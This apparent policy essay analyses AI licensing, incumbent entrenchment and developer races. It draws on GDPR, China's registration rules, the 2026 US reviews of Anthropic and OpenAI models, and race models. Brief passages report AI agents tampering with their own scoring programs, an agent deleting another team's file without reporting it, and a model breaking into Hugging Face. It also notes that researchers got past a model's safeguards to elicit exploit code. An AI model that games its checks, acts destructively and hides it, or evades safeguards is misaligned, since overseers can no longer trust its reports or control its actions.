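A size threshold creates a jump in costs for any firm that crosses it. Suppose a company earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, and a law costs $50 million a year for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Growing from $490 million to $510 million would add $4 million in profit and $50 million in compliance costs. The company would need about $750 million in revenue to be as well off as it was just below the threshold, so a firm that expected its revenue to settle between $500 million and $750 million would do better to stay just below the threshold. If the law cost $5 million a year, as a disclosure rule might, that range would end at $525 million.

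Slow-growing firms, such as a company that adapts models for law firms or hospitals, are the most likely to hold back. A start-up whose revenue doubles every year would get from $500 million to $750 million in about seven months and would hardly consider stopping. Computing thresholds are easier to avoid, because a developer can plan a run just below the limit and improve the model in other ways. It may give up some quality, but it avoids the delay, which would hurt it more. Congress could soften the jump by charging fees that rise with revenue and phasing in duties, as the tiers of the FRONTIER Act partly do.

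A fixed computing threshold gets stricter over time. When President Biden's executive order on AI set one at 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no known model had used that many in training. If the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, the $140 million run would cost about $23 million after five years, and a $50 million compliance bill would be more than twice the cost of training. By then such a model's abilities might be ordinary. Raising the threshold every year would keep small firms out of the law, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as those that first prompted it. Tests of ability avoid this problem, but a developer can know its result only after paying for them.

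### What Europe's privacy law did to competitors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts the use of personal data and carries fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. It requires no licence, but it is a useful comparison because it put a fixed legal burden on digital firms of every size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media tools. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers' systems each page contacted. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers and were more likely to keep the biggest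 ones. The market became 17 per cent more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

The GDPR could have had this effect without bankrupting small suppliers. Websites could be liable for what their suppliers did with data, and they may have trusted large ones to offer better products or lower legal risk. In the entry condition, this reduces V instead of raising F. An AI licence could work the same way if hospitals and banks responded by dealing only with developers they already knew. Approval might instead make buyers more willing to trust an unknown firm, as in the model by Carpenter and colleagues, but the GDPR gave small suppliers no such approval.

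By the end of 2018, the drop in suppliers per website and the rise in concentration had both disappeared, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Websites there still used 6 per cent fewer suppliers, and concentration was still 6.3 per cent higher. The recovery is not good evidence that the law was harmless, because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites had been adding suppliers for years, which would have hidden some of the loss. Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison, so they trust their estimate for the first week more than those for later months. The effects of a licence that officials enforced from the first day would look more like those in advertising.

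The figures for mobile apps are larger but less certain. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of apps to the GDPR, and found that the entry of new ones fell by 47.2 per cent. Their theory uses the same entry condition, in which a developer compares expected revenue with costs, and holds that the law raised costs and lowered revenue. Because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, the fall in entry should remove future hits along with failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations in their first year did fall nearly as much as the total number of new apps. They estimate that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

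Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had mostly measured Google's own removal of apps from its store. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was getting better at detecting copies. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR applied. The number of apps in Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell by about a tenth, rather than a third, over the following quarters.

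That criticism is strong against the figure for exits but weaker against the claim that the law deterred some entry, which has separate support. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019 and found that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, while one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey misses developers who gave up entirely. The law seems to have reduced the number of apps, though probably by nowhere near a third. Many apps cost little to make and earn little, so app developers resemble the small firms that build on frontier models more than they resemble frontier developers.

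### China's registration rules

China comes closest to requiring market-wide approval of AI models. Its Interim Measures of August 2023 require anyone offering generative AI that could influence public opinion to register it and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In practice, this covers most public chatbots and image generators.

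Many developers have entered anyway. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's latest registration notice, counts 1,245 services that had completed the full procedure by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. The total was 190 in August 2024 and, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 at the end of 2025. Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration because they call a model that has already passed. This route spares small firms from repeating their supplier's review, and an American licence could copy it.

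Whether China's filing procedure counts as licensing is disputed. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes companies giving provincial officials test accounts before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and resubmits it, sometimes several times. A company cannot formally fail, but it cannot launch until officials are satisfied, so the procedure works as a licence. Lawyers described rules that were poorly formalised and kept changing, and the regulator struggled with the number of applications. By February 2026 officials in Beijing had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

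A two-month wait for approval would use up two-thirds of a three-month lead, yet Chinese developers compete fiercely, partly because their domestic rivals wait too and partly because a company can sell to businesses or launch abroad while it waits. Chinese developers also face little competition at home from American chatbots, which raises V for all of them.

The reviews mostly check a model's outputs. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a recommended standard that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks and recommends that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled outputs contain none of them. It also recommends that developers not collect training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and that they make their models refuse extreme questions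 but answer all others.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an analysis by Bit Wise, explains that the 2024 draft of the standard puts political content first among the risks it covers. An earlier technical document had told developers to watch for models that could replicate themselves or help make biological weapons, but the draft dropped that passage. Developers run the standard's tests themselves, and officials then run their own. The draft asked models to refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden questions. NetEase, which advises companies on compliance, recommended at least 97 because provincial officials often wanted more than the text required.

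China's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can require approval before release and still have hundreds of competing services. It is weaker evidence about a licence aimed at catastrophic risk. A developer can fix a politically unacceptable answer with a filter or more training, but it may have no quick remedy if testers find that a model can design a pathogen, especially if it wants to publish the weights. The regulator also publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot count the firms that gave up. The totals count services rather than companies, and one company may have several.

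Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside universities and state institutes. Critics of licensing expect this sort of arrangement to favour insiders. Moonshot, which had the best open-weight model in the world by the end of 2026, is not listed among the drafters.

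## What case-by-case review of AI models did in the United States in 2026

China reviews AI models under published rules, whereas American officials started with individual cases. Without a licensing law, they held up the newest models of two companies in June 2026. By August they had a framework for reviewing future models, but they kept the framework private. This episode offers some direct evidence on whether requiring approval entrenches incumbents and invites rent-seeking.

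### An order that disclaimed any licence

In April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began working on an order about such models. President Trump postponed signing it in May, telling reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had spoken to Trump shortly before, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

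Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they released a model to other "trusted partners", whom officials would help select. Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence.

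The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. If the partners then had it to themselves for 13 days, as they later did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the public's wait could reach 43 days, almost half of a three-month lead. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue if officials took longer than the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on existing budgets.

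### How Anthropic's models went offline and came back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched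 off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though it added that government testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials may also have worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

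Lutnick restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex to his letter. He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable went back on sale the next day.

In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, and faster warnings about misuse. It said it would set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and donate computing for government testing and research. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to cooperate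 on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic promised to ask before its next launch.

Trump's order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later his Commerce Department imposed one under a different law. Representative Liccardo wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that this appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

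### Why OpenAI agreed to wait

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but said the step was short-term and that it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default.

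CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. A White House official disputed the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

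The official may have been right legally, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But a company's freedom to refuse depends on what it expects to happen if it does. Suppose GPT-5.6 would have earned $500 million a month but earned nothing during the 13-day preview. Complying would then have cost OpenAI about $217 million. If refusing risked an 18-day ban like Anthropic's, at a cost of $300 million, it made financial sense unless the chance of a ban was above 72 per cent.

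However, Lutnick's order had no end date, and nobody outside the talks knew in late June when Anthropic's models would return. A company that fears a three-month ban costing $1.5 billion should comply with a request if it thinks the chance of such a ban is more than about one in seven. An open-ended order against one company can therefore make a polite request to another very hard to refuse. Amodei had himself resisted calls to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

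### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials presented it at a White House meeting attended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. These companies had seen a draft and sent back changes. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that they could not scan or photograph the final text, so they were largely relying on memory, and that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents to the public.

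Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days, in a version as close as possible to the one they plan to launch. Several parts of the administration share the review. They hold the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access.

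Nolan takes the last point to mean that a company's own staff might be limited in how they use the model during the review. A licence that applied only at release would not restrict internal use, so the voluntary framework may go further than some licensing bills. It would also burden developers more, because they use their newest models in their own research.

The framework exempts open-weight models, at least once their developers have released them. It depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers do not share that wish. It therefore leaves out the Chinese open models that Washington worries about most.

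Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four agencies on 1 September, asking the court to make them process the request faster (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It argued in its complaint that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", since companies were already submitting models for review. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

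### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Late in September, six companies signed a second voluntary agreement with Trump, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. On 4 October, Trump named four officials to lead a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

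On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new rules. But its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

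In early December the six companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies therefore face less outside scrutiny than they would under the FRONTIER Act, which would require auditors to report every year.

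### Who gained and who lost ground

The best evidence of entrenchment is that the largest developers commented on the draft framework and heard the final version, while officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

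Incumbents also gained experience. After GPT-5.6 came out, Altman told CNBC that the next review would probably be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Carpenter predicted this advantage for companies a regulator already knows, and OpenAI gained it without favours. A newcomer would have to learn the process without a published text.

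The same companies may end up writing the standards. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards, and has invited others to join. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would raise the same concern as North Carolina's dental board, because its members could decide what their competitors had to do.

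On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies might distort the market, enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, and included the R Street Institute. Their agreement is notable because most of them have no models to sell. But they warned only of possible effects, and gave no example of a company that the framework had kept out.

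The restrictions fell on the leading companies. Anthropic's best model was suspended for 18 days, and OpenAI's reached most customers 13 days late. Companies behind the frontier could keep selling, because the framework covers only state-of-the-art models. In a 3 August letter to the administration, five senators wrote that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's suspension (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Other news could also have moved the price, but a rise is what one would expect if investors thought the order helped companies behind the frontier.

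The exemption for open-weight models has a less certain effect. It spares developers such as Moonshot a wait that closed competitors face. But some people in the industry told Nolan that it could also hurt these developers, by steering cautious customers towards closed models that the government has checked. Websites reacted similarly to Europe's privacy law, dropping small suppliers and keeping the largest. Nobody has yet measured whether hospitals or banks are choosing closed AI models for this reason. Moonshot's rise in the autumn suggests that any such effect was too weak to hold back the best open developer.

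The companies on the government's lists are possible winners that have had less attention. During the June restrictions, they could use the strongest hacking and coding tools while their competitors could not, which gave a security firm in Lutnick's annex an advantage over one outside it. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to chosen partners, so the government did not create this advantage, but it took over part of the decision about who got access.

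### Concessions, unequal treatment and offers of equity

Rent extraction requires both a threat and a payment. The threat to Anthropic is on record, but whether the company made a payment is less clear. A better classifier and early testing address the danger officials had cited, so they don't count as payment, just as a restaurant isn't paying an inspector when it fixes its refrigerator on the inspector's orders. The computing and staff for "shared government priorities" come closer to payment in kind, though Anthropic promised them for security research and described some of its commitments as a continuation of earlier work.

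OpenAI's concessions are harder to judge. Altman said the company made "many changes" during what he called a collaborative exchange with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not say what they were. The changes may all have concerned safety, but outsiders cannot check without a record of what officials asked for.

The government gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. Bias could explain the difference, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had called the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Timing could also explain it. Fable was already on sale when the Amazon report reached the government, so only an order could take it off the market quickly, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched its model. The most specific sign of bias is that officials left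 competing models alone, although Anthropic found that those models could do the same things. But officials might reasonably have worried more about a bypass in a stronger model.

Amazon sells its own models, and a report by its researchers led to the removal of a competitor's product from the market. But Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so it lost revenue too, and none of the published accounts suggests a commercial motive. The case still shows how a company could use a discretionary review against a rival, by sending officials evidence of a weakness that many models share.

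Companies lobbied over individual decisions. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials while the company's models were offline. People familiar with the talks said in a report carried by Fortune (2026) that Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction. If the choice of negotiator matters, the decision depends on more than test results. Anthropic had also just filed to go public, and Bove observed that open hostility with the administration could get in the way of the listing. A start-up would have less to lose but would probably find it harder to get a meeting with the Commerce Secretary.

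On 2 July, six days after OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government a 5 per cent stake in the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models widely.

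The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI simply traded shares for approval. Altman first pitched a government stake in early 2025, more than a year before the reviews began. Other developers would contribute similar stakes under the proposal, which Trump had publicly praised in early June. Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies". OpenAI got its release within a week, and no one has reported that it handed over any shares.

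The offer still raises a problem for later reviews, because a government that owned shares in the leading developers would profit when their models sold well and would have a financial reason to be strict with newcomers in which it had no stake.

There is firmer evidence from the chip industry that this administration was willing to charge for permission. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Lutnick's department used the same kind of licence against Anthropic, but no one has reported a similar payment for an AI model.

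Other fears remain hypothetical. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model but not the Democrats, approving a company in which the president's family had invested while delaying its rival, or secretly demanding changes to what a model says about politics. He cited no case of this happening in the reviews, and granted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. Secrecy makes such abuses easier to commit and harder to find, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

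### What a statute would change

This evidence comes from two companies and one administration over about six months. Neither company was a newcomer, so the cases cannot show whether newcomers would wait longer. A start-up that dropped its plans because of the secret framework would not appear in the news, and frontier models take so long to build that any fall in entry would appear later. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic may also have affected the first case in ways that would not recur.

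A statutory licence would differ from case-by-case review most in the features that caused the trouble. The five senators asked the administration to state its standards, its legal authority, which officials decide, how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal, and how the administration records the changes it asks for. A good licensing law would settle those questions before the first application. The arbitrariness of the review in June is therefore better evidence against discretion without rules than against licences, and the senators took it as a reason for Congress to legislate.

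In another respect, a licence could probably do more harm than the reviews did. The reviews were voluntary in form and exempted open-weight models, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. If such a law covered open models, their developers would have to wait for officials' approval, and some might stop publishing their weights.

A statute would also have to deal with powers that officials already hold. Trump disclaimed a licence, but that did not stop Lutnick, whose authority came from export control law. A published standard and a deadline would protect a developer very little if the Commerce Secretary could bypass the process with an export order. The FRONTIER Act's ban on other federal restrictions would close only part of this gap, because an official could cite foreign espionage instead of catastrophic risk.

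## Whether rivalry between developers makes AI safer

If developers skimp on testing to release before one another, a market with fewer of them might be safer. Some of the entrenchment that critics of licensing fear would then have a benefit, though those critics count every lost competitor as a harm.

### Why several developers might be safer than one

A customer who distrusts one developer can leave only if another sells something comparable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes this point and adds that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Newcomers can also make caution their selling point, as former OpenAI employees aimed to do when they founded Anthropic in 2021. A licence that favoured established firms might have stopped them.

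Amodei claims that Anthropic's example has improved the rest of the industry, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He says customers only sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is judging his own strategy, and rivals may take an interest in a practice without adopting it. He also concedes that although Anthropic has more influence when it leads the field, staying ahead speeds everyone up.

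Another argument is that having several independent developers avoids a single point of failure. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are unrelated. A hospital that can switch between all five loses its AI service only if they all fail, a one in 10 billion chance. But if any one failure could cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 4.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a lone developer. Catastrophic risk also depends heavily on the least careful developer. More developers could still help if their models are good at defending against dangerous ones.

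### Whether buyers reward caution

There is little direct evidence that customers pay more for a safer model, but they can compare models on safety. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

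In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 8.0, 18.6 and 62.8 per cent, respectively.

Two commercial leaders may have low cheating rates because buyers reward reliability, or because leading firms can afford more safety work. But Google can afford that work too, and its results suggest that a large company can sell a model that cheats often. To tell whether buyers care, one would have to see whether they switch after reading the results.

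Buyers have even less reason to care about harm to strangers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examines this problem using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations. The car owner pays for the test and wants a pass, while the neighbours breathe the exhaust. Stations with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Where rules restricted prices, new stations used leniency to win business.

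The study strengthens the worry that AI verifiers would be lenient if developers chose and paid them, and suggests that competition between verifiers would make them more so. The study applies less directly to developers. Some of their customers want a model that refuses less, and the filter that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back on sale also blocked harmless coding requests. A rival with a looser filter could win those customers. But a developer, unlike an inspection station, has a reputation and a valuable company to lose if its product causes a disaster.

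### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal argument that rivalry is dangerous. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

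Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or s·e, so the cut gains the team ε·s·e/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

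s = μ/(e·n),

and teams choose full safety if that comes to 1 or more. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from overtaking a rival stays the same.

The risk also depends on what teams know about one another. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1 and e is 0.5. At this μ, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

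| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", a team that knows it is weak takes more risk. When all abilities are public, the leader cuts its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by taking more risk to overtake it. The leader's safety level is then Δ/e, where Δ is its advantage in ability and e measures how much each team minds a rival winning. If e is 0.5, a leader 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Two well-matched rivals that know each other's abilities can therefore be more dangerous than three that know no one's, including their own.

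These percentages depend on invented values, and different ones can reverse the effect of adding teams. If μ is 5, so that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, and each team knows only its own ability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win.

### How well the model fits frontier AI

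The model has one race, one prize and no customers or regulators, and only the winner's AI can do harm. Frontier developers release new models every few months and several sell at once, so a company that loses one round can recover in the next. This should weaken the temptation to gamble. But the losers' AIs could also cause a catastrophe, so extra developers are more dangerous than the model implies. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

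Much depends on how far precautions slow a developer down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models during training uses about 20 per cent more computing. On a fixed set of chips, a stage of training that took 50 days would take 60. That is a handicap against a rival with a lead of three months or less, but it is far from the theoretical model's extreme case, in which caution sets a team back by as much as the gap between the best and worst teams. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it underestimated the model's abilities, so haste was not the only cause of the lapse.

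In later models of AI races, buyers can punish carelessness. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but a careless one may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose the market is worth $100 million, precautions cost $5 million and a careless developer works twice as fast. Two careful developers earn $45 million each. If one drops its precautions, it earns two-thirds of the market, about $67 million, unless it is found out. Dropping precautions is therefore more profitable on average unless the chance of being found out is above about one in three. Public tests like Gray Swan's raise that chance without a licence, but only for faults that buyers care about.

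A developer's position in the race may matter too. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and responded to what their opponent had just done. The game was simplified, so it is weak evidence of how often companies would cut corners. But it suggests that a licence that reviews newcomers more slowly could be risky, because developers that fall further behind may take more risks in areas that officials don't monitor.

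Recent theory mostly supports the worry about the number of firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. It also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden abilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. That conflicts with the finding that ignorance is safest. Secrecy may make a single race safer, but firms that want to slow down together need to check that the others are slowing down too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also counts secrecy among the harms of racing because it stifles public debate about the risks.

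There are also ways to ease the race without reducing the number of developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, lowering the enmity between teams (e) has the same effect as removing teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which reduces what a firm gains by winning.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

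Developers' own safety policies allow for pressure from rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The clause's stated purpose is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, but it still applied the existing version when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

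Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

It makes sense for one company to loosen its filter if terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model, because a strict filter then mainly drives away honest customers. But if every company does this, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. Suppose one developer blocks 60 per cent of attacks and two others block 95 per cent. Each of the two could drop to 70 per cent and still be more protective than the weakest. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should limit that decline, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the condition. A licence that required the weakest developer to block 95 per cent would remove the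 others' justification for loosening their filters.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they act as their developer intends. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the model's release also slips by six weeks, and it would have earned $500 million a month, Anthropic gives up about $750 million.

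The delay slows the arrival of dangerous AI much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because rivals keep working, but also because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A law that made every developer postpone one training run might therefore not gain much time either. The delay was also meant to improve security, which would make the model harder to steal even if it arrived on the same day.

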